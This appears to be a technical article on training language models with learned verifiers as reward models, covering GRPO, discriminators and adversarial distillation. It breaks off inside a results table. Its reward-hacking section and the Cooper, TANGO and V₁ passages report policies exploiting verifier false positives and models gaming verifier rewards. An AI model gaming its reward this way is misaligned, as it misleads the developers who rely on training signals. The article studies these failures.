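# Using learned verifiers as reward models for distillation, preference learning and proof checking

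## What a learned verifier is and how its score trains a model

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge another model's output. It takes in a problem and an attempted solution, or a question and an answer, and returns a numerical score. Developers can use the score to rank candidates and keep the best one, or to train the model that wrote them. During training, this model (the policy) writes answers, the verifier scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Any learned model whose score serves as the reward in this way is a reward model.

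Some tasks don't need a learned verifier because an exact checker, a program that decides correctness by rule, can compare a final answer with a known one, run unit tests on code or, with the proof assistant Lean, confirm every step of a formally written proof. No such program exists for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose or for good advice. Exact checks are also narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward for the right final answer ignores the steps that led to it. Learned verifiers can assess more than exact checkers can, but they make mistakes. The mistake that matters most in training is the false positive, a wrong output that the verifier accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts.

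### One flawed passage and three labels

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes a passage that a language model wrote while working on "wise numbers", which are whole numbers of the form a² − b² with a and b positive. The model factors n as (a − b)(a + b) and concludes that every odd n qualifies. For even n, it correctly shows that n must be divisible by 4 and that n/4 must be the product of two different whole numbers. It then claims that such a pair exists whenever n/4 is at least 1. This fails for n = 4, because 1 factors only as 1 × 1, which makes b zero.

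A verifier could learn to judge whether this reasoning is sound. The verifier in Liu and colleagues' system returned NO and gave n = 4 as the counterexample. The reward uses only the verdict, not the explanation, which contained two errors. It wrongly listed cases where n/4 is the square of a prime as failures (16 = 25 − 9 works), and it accepted the claim about odd numbers, which fails at n = 1.

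A different verifier could learn to tell whether a particular teacher model wrote the passage. It would be trained on text from the teacher and text from some other source. A learned verifier trained to separate two classes of text is called a discriminator. Liu and colleagues trained one to separate the reasoning of Google's Gemini from that of DeepSeek's model. The slip at n = 4 would lower such a discriminator's score only to the extent that it makes the text less like Gemini's. A mid-paragraph "Wait, but" might affect the score more, and a flawless argument can score badly if its style is unlike Gemini's.

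Or the verifier could learn which of two passages a person would prefer. A reader who never tries n = 4 may well like the confident flawed passage better than a correct one cluttered with special cases. (Liu and colleagues suggest alignment with human reasoning as an extension of their method, but left the test to future work.)

One verifier could therefore score a few lines as unsound while another scores them as probably the teacher's and a third as preferred by readers, without contradiction. The three verifiers might share an architecture and return numbers on the same scale, but what each number means depends on the labels used in training, so it is worth checking where those labels came from. Liu and colleagues prepared their verifier using yes/no soundness verdicts from another model, GPT-o4-mini, so it initially learned that model's standard of soundness, including its mistakes.

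### Two losses

When each example carries its own yes/no label, the usual training loss is cross-entropy. Let y be 1 for a sound passage and 0 for a flawed one, and let p be the verifier's estimated probability of "sound":

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

If the verifier gives the wise-number passage p = 0.9, the loss is −log 0.1, about 2.30 (natural logarithms), because the label is 0. At p = 0.2, the loss would be −log 0.8, about 0.22. Training lowers p on passages like this one, and pushes hardest where p is furthest from the label.

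The label can apply to a step or to a whole solution. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a process reward model, which learns from one label per reasoning step, and an outcome reward model, which learns from a single label for the final answer, copied onto every token of the solution. If the wise-number solution reached the right final answer despite its faulty passage, that passage would get a 1 under outcome labeling and a 0 under step labeling.

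Preferences come as pairs, with no absolute label on either answer. The Bradley–Terry loss handles this by giving each answer a score r and turning the gap between the scores into a probability. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

If the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the model assigns the human's choice a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Swapping the scores lowers the probability to 0.27 and raises the loss to about 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither value. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no fixed zero point, and a score of 3 on its own does not mean that an answer is good.

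Whether a verifier's score tracks correctness or approval depends on the training data, not on the choice between cross-entropy and Bradley–Terry loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some researchers train Bradley–Terry models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The score then tracks correctness, even though the loss is the same as for human preferences.

### From forgeries to school mathematics

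The discriminator in a generative adversarial network is also trained with cross-entropy to tell two sources of data apart. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced these networks for generating images and other data. A generator makes samples, a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real, and the two train in alternation. In the ideal end state, the generator matches the distribution of the real data exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every sample. The best possible discriminator's output depends only on how likely a sample is under each source, so the sample's quality affects its score only through those likelihoods.

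In that design the generator learns from a gradient passed back through the discriminator, which requires a differentiable path from the score to the generator's weights. A language model breaks this path each time it picks a discrete word. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoided the problem in work on simulated robots. They trained a discriminator to separate an expert's actions from the learner's, then gave its output to a reinforcement learning algorithm as a penalty to minimize, so the learner needed only the score and not its gradient. Across nine control tasks their method usually reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a simulated humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried.

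The formula that converts a probability to a reward can affect how long the learner's episodes last. If D is the probability that an action is the expert's, the reward −log(1 − D) is always positive and the reward log D is always negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that an always-positive reward can lead a learner to loop near the expert's path, collecting reward at each step, without finishing the task. An always-negative reward favours ending the episode early. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained over 500,000 agents. On tasks where longer episodes went with better behaviour, they found that the positive formula did much better than the others until they corrected for episode length. They concluded that much of the apparent imitation came from the bias toward longer episodes.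 Liu and colleagues' system averages its verdicts over the passages of a solution, so extra passages alone do not add reward.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced learned verifiers for mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per training problem from a fine-tuned model, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier on the labelled solutions. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions, and the top one became the answer. This improved performance by roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that their labels counted flawed reasoning with a right answer as correct. They also found that accuracy fell once the verifier chose among more than about 400 candidates, and suggested that a wider search turns up solutions that fool it. They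 used the verifier's score only to select solutions, not to update the weights of the model that wrote them.

### GRPO, step by step

Many of the later systems that do train on the score use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The current policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question; 8 or 16 is common.
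2. The reward model or exact checker scores every answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Two brakes limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction since sampling. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, holds the policy near a reference copy of itself.

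With a clipping limit of 20%, for instance, a favoured token whose probability has already risen from 0.10 to 0.13 gets no further increase from that batch. DeepSeekMath made only one update per batch of samples, so clipping had no effect in that run, and the KL penalty limited how much the model changed.

GRPO's predecessor, PPO, estimates the expected reward with an extra model about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group mean instead. The group mean also suits Bradley–Terry scores, because any constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in step 3. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO with a learned reward model raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

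If a verifier gives each of eight answers in a group a reward of 0 or 1 and accepts only one, the mean reward is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354. The accepted answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.354, or about 2.47, and each rejected answer's advantage is about −0.35. If the verifier accepts five, the mean is 0.625, the standard deviation is about 0.518, and each accepted answer's advantage is only about 0.72.

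| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage, each accepted answer | Advantage, each rejected answer | Weight of the group's whole update (even split = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.21 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 | 0.66 |

Advantages in a group sum to zero, so a lone accepted answer has to balance seven rejected ones by itself. That is why a rare success moves the policy more than any other single accepted answer. It does not make for the largest update overall. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with 0/1 rewards the group's update is the contrast between accepted and rejected answers multiplied by the group's standard deviation, which peaks at an even split. The last column of the table follows from their formula. (They divide by eight rather than seven inside the standard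 deviation, which makes the lone answer's advantage 2.65. Software differs on this.)

When all eight attempts at a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick calculated that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. A learned verifier can usefully break some of these ties. Liu and colleagues argue that scoring the reasoning lets a policy learn from the better of several failed attempts.

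A learned verifier can also reward a wrong answer when all eight answers are wrong. An exact checker would reject them all, and the policy wouldn't change. A learned verifier with a false-positive rate of 5% will accept at least one of the eight about 34% of the time, if its errors are independent. Usually it will accept exactly one, which then gets an advantage of 2.47. On problems that the policy never solves, every acceptance is a false positive. Graded scores have a related weakness, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of a difference. Seven answers scored 0.50 and one scored 0.51 produce the same advantages as seven scored 0 and one scored 1.

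### Reward hacking

If the verifier's false positives share some feature, such as a confident tone or a familiar phrase, the policy will produce more of it and the score will rise. This is reward hacking, in which the trained reward increases while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that training actually uses, and call the pair hackable if there are two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. In their example, a robot cleans a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but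 not hackable, because it never scores the worse of two outcomes higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if every randomised policy is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant. Any useful verifier is therefore hackable in theory. They concede that their definition is conservative, since it requires only that some change of policy could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Developers want to know whether training will find such a change. In an earlier experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, which used hand-built proxies, training did find one in five of nine settings.

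*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as optimisation for a proxy that leaves the policy with lower true reward than the base policy. This excludes the common case in which the verifier's score climbs but the policy gets no better, which the wider sense of the term includes. Under either definition, someone has to measure the true reward separately, because the verifier's score rises whether the policy has learned to handle n = 4 or has learned a wording of the false claim that the verifier accepts.

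## Training an error detector together with a reasoning model

A frozen verifier has a fixed set of mistakes, and a policy trained against it for long enough may learn to exploit them. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, which Liu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, updates the verifier alongside the policy, so a wording that earns undeserved reward early in training may stop earning it later. The verifier is a discriminator that marks short slices of reasoning as sound or unsound. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter policy distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator from the same family. A second pair used 8-billion-parameter Llama models in both roles.

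### The procedure and its rewards

1. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developers cut DeepSeek-R1's solutions to a tenth of the training problems into slices, and GPT-o4-mini labels each slice yes or no for soundness. They drop surplus labels until the two classes are equal in size, then fine-tune the discriminator on the rest.
2. In each round of joint training, the policy writes reasoning and final answers for a batch of problems.
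3. A program cuts the reasoning at line breaks and at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". It merges neighbouring pieces until a new thought begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens.
4. The discriminator writes a brief analysis of each slice, then YES or NO, then an explanation. Its output stops at 128 tokens, which keeps the verdict and cuts the explanation short.
5. The policy earns the average of its verdicts, plus a point if the final answer is right.
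6. The discriminator also scores an equal number of reference slices, and earns a reward of its own.
7. GRPO updates both models. The main run lasted 400 rounds.

Let rᵢ be 1 if the discriminator accepts slice i and 0 if it does not. Let A be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let D(x) be the discriminator's estimated probability that slice x is a reference slice. The rewards, with Liu and colleagues' weights, are:

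slice reward S = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

policy reward = 1 × A + 1 × S

origin reward O = average of log D(x) over reference slices + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated slices

agreement reward G = share of generated slices whose verdict rᵢ equals A

discriminator reward = 1 × O + 0.5 × G

With equal weights on A and S, a right answer gets a reward between 1 and 2, and a wrong one gets between 0 and 1. The discriminator therefore cannot rank a wrong answer above a right one, though the two tie if every slice of the wrong answer passes and every slice of the right one fails. It does affect the ranking within each group. When all the answers to a problem are wrong, the discriminator's scores alone determine which of them GRPO reinforces.

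Averaging the slice scores discards the location of any error the discriminator finds, which Liu and colleagues list among their limitations. Suppose a wrong solution has ten slices and the discriminator correctly rejects only the seventh. The solution gets S = 0.9. If the other wrong solutions in its group score around 0.6, it has a positive advantage, and GRPO makes every token in it more likely, including those in the seventh slice.

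Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, depended on the length of the slices. It stayed between 61.0% and 61.5% for slices of 320 to 800 tokens, but fell to 57.4% at 160 and 56.5% at 1,120. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that very short slices often contain no explicit error to learn from, while very long ones nearly always contain at least one, so almost every label becomes NO. Cutting at fixed lengths, regardless of where a thought ended, gave 58.7%. Having a language model choose the cuts gave 61.6% but took nearly twice the training time.

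### How a sound slice gets the wrong label

Neither of the discriminator's two rewards comes from anyone checking a slice. For example, a policy computing 17 × 24 might correctly write that this equals 340 + 68, then in a later slice add these to get 418 instead of 408.

The final answer is wrong, so A = 0, and the discriminator gets the agreement reward for rejecting both slices, even though the first is sound. If a second error had cancelled the first and produced 408, the discriminator would have got the reward for accepting all the slices, including the two flawed ones. Liu and colleagues assume that right answers come from sound reasoning more often than wrong answers do, which is probably true on average, and they acknowledge that the signal is noisy.

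The origin reward also mislabels this slice, but because the policy wrote it. The reward works like the cross-entropy loss with the slice's source as the label, so training lowers D for this slice but would raise it if the same line came from a reference solution. The origin reward therefore tracks correctness only to the extent that the reference solutions are sounder than the policy's. It can equally teach a style, which Liu and colleagues used it to do in a separate demonstration with Gemini's reasoning as the reference.

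There is still a case for using both rewards. On a set of problems where the policy is right 90% of the time, a discriminator that always returns YES earns an agreement reward of 0.9 without reading its input. The origin reward discourages this because half the slices it covers come from the policy, and it penalizes high values of D on those slices. The agreement reward ties the verdicts to correctness, which the origin reward doesn't take into account.

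### What each part contributed

Liu and colleagues added the components one at a time to the 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| The same, plus an untuned critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| The same, plus a frozen, fine-tuned discriminator | 58.6 | 42.0 |
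| Co-trained discriminator, agreement reward only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Co-trained discriminator, origin reward only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Co-trained discriminator, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The headline gain of 7.3 points on AIME 2024 is measured from the starting model, and ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 of those points. Adding an untuned critic barely helps, and it slightly lowers the score on AIME 2025. The fine-tuned discriminator adds 2.3 points to ordinary training even when frozen, and updating it during training adds another 2.7. The frozen discriminator judged slices of solutions, while the untuned critic graded whole ones, so the table doesn't show how much of the frozen discriminator's gain came from GPT-o4-mini's labels and how much from the slicing.

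Each AIME problem counts for 3.3 points, so the advantage over ordinary training is about a problem and a half. Liu and colleagues averaged over 30 samples per problem, from three training runs, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't add problems to the test. The main steps come in the same order in both years, which gives the result some support. The agreement and origin rewards differ by only 0.8 points in one year and 0.5 in the other, which is too little to draw a conclusion from.

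On other benchmarks, the method helped most where the starting model was weak. It raised that model's score from 18.4% to 24.9% on the hard part of LiveMathBench, but only from 94.3% to 94.8% on MATH500. A version trained on programming problems scored 43.6% on LiveCodeBench, up from the starting model's 37.4%.

The extra judging adds little training time if the explanations stay short. Ordinary reinforcement learning took 16 hours on eight H100 processors, and joint training took 19. Without the 128-token limit on explanations, joint training took 43 hours and reached 60.8%, no better than with the limit.

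### Three slices and no final answer

Liu and colleagues also trained a policy without the final-answer reward. The policy stopped after three slices, and its reward came only from the discriminator's verdicts on those slices. This run took 6 hours and reached 57.7% on AIME 2024, while ordinary reinforcement learning took 16 hours and reached 56.3%.

Most of the saving comes from not generating full solutions, which can run to thousands of tokens. Accuracy held up, which is more surprising because training used only about the first thousand tokens of each solution. Perhaps a better opening leads to a better solution, or the discriminator may have transferred some of GPT-o4-mini's standard of soundness to the reasoning model. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The 1.4-point lead is less than half a problem, so it is safer to conclude that training on partial traces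 matched the accuracy of ordinary training with well under half the compute, though it fell short of the full method's 61.3%.

Liu and colleagues argue that because this version needs no checkable answer, it extends naturally to mathematical proofs. They tested neither this nor the preference alignment they also propose. The three-slice run is weak evidence for proofs because its problems all had checkable answers, and an exact checker could show afterwards that the policy had not gone wrong. A discriminator that reads only the opening would also miss an error in a proof's last step.

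### A right verdict with a wrong reason

The discriminator was right to reject the passage on wise numbers, but part of its written reason was wrong. The policy had claimed that every multiple of 4 is wise. This fails only at 4, because for any larger multiple n, the factors 1 and n/4 are different and give a solution. The discriminator's opening analysis correctly noted that a suitable pair of factors does not always exist, but its explanation after the verdict blamed cases where n/4 is the square of a prime, such as 16 and 36. It gave n/4 = 1 as its example, although 1 is not the square of a prime.

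Language models write from left to right, so an explanation that follows a verdict cannot have produced it. In this slice, the bad explanation did not affect the reward, which depends only on the verdict.

A single correct verdict doesn't show whether the discriminator's bad reason will affect training. Suppose the policy's next attempt correctly states that every multiple of 4 from 8 upward is wise. If the bad reason reflects how the discriminator judges, the discriminator will reject this true statement because of 16 and 36, and training will push the policy away from it. If the discriminator judged soundly and only added the bad reason afterward, it will accept the statement.

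The discriminator also wrongly accepted 1 as a wise number in that passage. Another slice that Liu and colleagues print concludes that the 2015th wise number is 2687. The right answer is 2689, and counting both 1 and 4 as wise gives 2687. A policy that learned to exclude 4 but not 1 would get 2688, which is still wrong. The discriminator rejected this slice too, correctly objecting that the policy had not done the count, but its explanation again treated 1 as a wise number. Here the exact answer check penalises an error that the slice verdicts cannot, because the discriminator shares it with the policy.

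The discriminator's rejection of a third printed slice looks undeserved. In that slice, the policy guessed a pattern in a recursively defined sequence and dropped the guess after finding counterexamples. The values it listed are right if the sequence starts at 0. The discriminator labelled the analysis superficial and returned NO. Its instructions are to judge whether reasoning is "reasonable, rigorous, and accurate", and exploration can be accurate without being rigorous. Penalising such exploration may discourage useful work, because ruling out a wrong idea narrows the search.

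A yes/no judge has a fair chance of being right by luck, so correct verdicts with bad reasons are common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques on a task of choosing the better of two answers. The rate of correct choices with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. When models solved mathematics problems themselves, right answers from invalid reasoning were extremely rare, because a numerical answer is hard to reach by accident. Judging a mathematical slice is more like choosing between two answers than solving a problem. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) similarly points out that image verifiers rewarded only for their verdicts can earn the reward by guessing or by following surface patterns.

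One remedy is to reward the judge only when its verdict and its reason are both right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that this raised the consistency of a reward model's reasons with the expected ones from 25% to 37%, which still leaves most of the reasons wrong. The method also requires a way to check the reasons, which for proof graders has meant training a second model, a meta-verifier.

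### When the verifier is the only reward

In Liu and colleagues' ablation, a frozen discriminator was somewhat worse than a co-trained one but still improved on ordinary training. Training also used an exact answer check throughout as a safeguard. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) removed this safeguard and got a very different result.

Their verifier reads the question, the known answer and the policy's solution, and scores whether the solution is correct. To train it, they collected 65,000 solutions from 11 models and kept the 58,700 on which a rule-based checker and a language model gave the same label. The trained verifier agreed with 89.4% of the labels in VerifyBench, a test set for verifiers. But when they froze it and used it as the only reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 54.9% to 38.9%.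 Around step 120, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on MATH500 dropped.

Cooper updates the verifier with one pair of solutions per problem. The better solution is one that the policy generated and the rule-based checker accepted. The worse one is the same solution after an assistant model has changed it to reach an answer that the checker confirms is wrong. A Bradley–Terry loss then widens the gap between their scores. The rule-based checker suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong solution. On VerifyBench, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct. It missed 37% of the correct solutions, often because the answer was in an unexpected format, but this does little harm because Cooper uses only accepted solutions as positive examples.

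With these updates the policy reached 58.0%, and the reward stayed near 0.5. The verifier's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed around 89.7% throughout, almost the same as the frozen verifier's 89.4%, yet the two verifiers produced policies 19 points apart. A fixed benchmark measures a verifier's mistakes on other models' solutions, and the policy had moved to outputs that the benchmark doesn't contain.

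The rule-based checker alone gave 57.5%, half a point less than Cooper. A 1-billion-parameter Llama policy showed the same pattern, scoring 24.8% with the frozen verifier, 42.2% with the rule and 42.7% with Cooper. Hong and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a frozen verifier can fail badly as the sole reward, but much weaker evidence that a co-trained verifier beats an exact checker where one is available.

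### Step scores from answer labels

Cooper scores whole solutions. Three other methods get scores for individual steps or tokens, as Liu and colleagues do, without anyone labelling a step.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, known as PRIME, make the verifier a language model and read the reward off its probabilities. The reward for a token is

β × log( verifier's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token )

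with β = 0.05. A token that the verifier gives a probability of 0.30 and the reference model 0.20 earns about +0.02. Adding up the tokens gives a score for the whole solution, and a cross-entropy loss trains this total to predict whether the final answer is right. The verifier and the reference model begin as identical copies of the starting policy, so every token reward is zero at first, and differences appear as answer labels come in.

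PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for training on final answers alone. Each step took longer (680 seconds against 531), but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. Cui and colleagues also trained a verifier in advance on 500,000 extra examples. When they kept it frozen, it accurately told right solutions from wrong ones at first, but got steadily worse as the policy changed. Even when they updated it, it did worse than one with no advance training. They suspect the extra examples, which came from other models, were too unlike the policy's own output.

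It is less clear whether the token scores locate errors, because the loss constrains only their sum. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that found such token rewards can fit the training data as well as explicit step scores do, but often generalise poorly.

The verifier in *RL Tango* (2025), or TANGO, writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. Reinforcement learning rewards it for matching the final verdict to the answer's correctness, with a smaller reward for following the format. This is similar to Liu and colleagues' agreement reward, but it doesn't penalize the verifier for accepting a sound step in a failed solution. In the 17 × 24 example, TANGO's verifier can accept the first step, reject the second, reject the solution and receive full reward. Under the agreement reward, accepting the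 first slice would lower the discriminator's reward.

Early in training most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and TANGO's verifier collapsed into answering "incorrect" every time. Giving more weight to whichever class was rarer in the batch fixed this. To limit reward hacking, TANGO also reduces the weight of the policy's step rewards during training, from 0.1 to 0.001 under GRPO. TANGO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% with GRPO alone to 46.1%.

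*RL Tango* also tested the step verdicts directly on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, where a program can compute the right result of every step. The verifier's step verdicts improved even though training didn't reward them individually. When the verifier was frozen, the policy made no progress for 20 training steps and finished below a policy trained using GRPO without a verifier. On ProcessBench, where people have marked the first error in solutions to mathematics problems, the trained verifier's average F1 score, which combines its accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, was 43.9 out of 100. That was a good score for a verifier of its size, but it still misplaced many errors.

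Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, return to the origin reward but choose the reference differently. They store solutions by the policy that reached the right answer, and train a discriminator to tell these from the policy's current output. With f as the discriminator's learned score for a step and π as the policy's probability of writing it,

D = eᶠ / (eᶠ + π), and the reward log( D / (1 − D) ) simplifies to f − log π.

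If two steps have the same f, one that the policy writes with probability 0.05 gets 2.30 more reward than one it writes with probability 0.5. The reward therefore favours steps that are typical of past successes but that the policy still rarely takes. It measures resemblance to solutions selected for correctness, and these reflect a teacher's style only if the developers add outside solutions to the store. Even a correct new solution counts as a negative example while the discriminator trains.

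Jin and colleagues weighted this reward equally with a final-answer reward and found that the combination worked better than either alone. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 57.5%. They also reused the discriminator at test time to choose among 64 solutions. Averaged over four models that wrote the solutions, it beat a verifier trained on step labels by 2.4 points and a PRIME-style verifier by 1.4.

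| Method | What trains the verifier | What rewards the policy | Frozen against co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner, Liu and colleagues | Origin of slices; agreement with the final answer | Answer check + slice verdicts | 58.6% against 61.3% (AIME 2024) |
| Cooper, Hong and colleagues | Checked solution against a corrupted copy | Verifier's score only | 38.9% against 58.0% (five benchmarks) |
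| PRIME, Cui and colleagues | Correctness of the final answer | Answer check + token scores | Frozen verifier's accuracy fell; updated one's rose |
| TANGO, *RL Tango* | Correctness of its overall verdict | Answer check + step verdicts | Frozen finished below no verifier (toy task) |
| AIRL-S, Jin and colleagues | Stored correct solutions against current output | Answer check + step scores | No direct comparison |

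Jin and colleagues report that AIRL-S beats PRIME by 5.1 points on three mathematics benchmarks, and *RL Tango* reports that TANGO beats it by 4.7 points on five. The two papers used different starting models and trained their own versions of PRIME, so these margins can't be used to compare AIRL-S with TANGO. In the one column where the methods can be compared, co-training did better in every test. Wu (2026) reports the same result in *RLAC* for critics of free-form text and code.

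Co-training can fail in its own ways, especially when one model both writes and verifies solutions. *V₁* (2026) describes a collapse in which the model writes solutions that are easy to recognise as wrong, then earns the verifier's reward for rejecting them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that training the verifier on labelled examples does not fully stop its scores from inflating. Because the two roles share weights, an update that helps the writer can also make the verifier more likely to accept the writer's output. *Soft-SVeRL* therefore adds a direct penalty for YES verdicts on items that fail.

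## Distilling a teacher known only through its text

The main experiments with Generative Adversarial Reasoner used resemblance to reference solutions as a proxy for soundness. Distillation trains a student model to behave like a stronger teacher model, so resemblance is the goal itself. Developers who run the teacher themselves can see the probability it gives to every possible next token, but companies that sell access to a model usually return only its text.

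The standard method for a text-only teacher is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. With q as the student's probability of writing a given text,

loss = −log q( teacher's answer | prompt )

Training on a teacher's solutions needs only stored text, but the student never practises continuing from its own words. Suppose the student is working out 17 × 24 and writes that 340 + 68 is 418. The teacher's solution gives 408 and doesn't show how to continue from 418. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) connects this problem to an older result about imitation. If a learner errs at a small, steady rate while following an expert, its total error can in the worst case grow with the square of the number of steps, because one mistake may lead to situations that no demonstration covered. Feedback on the learner's own attempts slows that growth,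 provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

A teacher with visible probabilities can give this feedback by scoring each token the student writes. If the teacher is text-only, developers can instead get scores by training a discriminator on the teacher's answers or by asking the teacher to judge the student's.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, November 2025) took the first route with Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a method developed at Microsoft. The main teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

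1. The developers send the teacher 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and store its answers.
2. They warm up both models for one pass through the data. The student learns by plain fine-tuning. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives one score for a prompt and answer, and it learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
3. The student then writes eight answers to each prompt.
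4. The discriminator scores all eight, along with the stored teacher answer.
5. GRPO updates the student, using the discriminator's score as the reward.
6. The Bradley–Terry loss updates the discriminator on eight pairs. In each pair the teacher's answer is the chosen one and a student answer is the rejected one.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat for two more passes through the data.

The teacher does no work after step 1. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors.

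With D as the discriminator's score, x as the prompt, y as the teacher's answer and G(x) as the student's, the two models play a minimax game over a single quantity:

max over G, min over D, of the average of −log σ( D(y) − D(G(x)) )

If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 0, the loss is about 0.13. Updating the discriminator lowers the loss by widening the gap between the scores, while updating the student raises the loss by increasing the student's score. If the student's answers became indistinguishable from the teacher's, the discriminator could do no better than score them equally, which gives a loss of about 0.69. As with other discriminators trained to identify a text's source, truth and helpfulness affect the reward only if they help distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's.

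The two updates also depend on different comparisons. The discriminator learns to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, while GRPO relies on differences between its scores for the student's eight answers. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from PRIME's) proved that for a given average student score, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2, the average loss is 0.18 when two student answers score 1 and −1, and 0.13 when both score 0.

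In a GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student, the spread of scores in about 8.5% of groups was less than 15% of the overall spread. GRPO scales up the differences in such a group even if they are mostly noise. Cui and colleagues added a penalty that pulls each group's scores toward the spacing of a bell curve. This cut the share of narrow groups to under 2%, and in all of those the student had written the same answer eight times. They report better results than GAD's across several teachers and students. However, the penalty spreads scores even when the answers are equally good, so it could also create false distinctions.

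### Results against plain fine-tuning

Chi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the students. GPT-4o writes its own answer to each prompt, then grades its answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's grade as a percentage of the two grades combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The in-domain test used 500 held-out prompts from the same collection as the training data. The last three columns average scores over three other instruction sets, Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna.

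| Student | In-domain: before | Fine-tuned | GAD | Other sets: before | Fine-tuned | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
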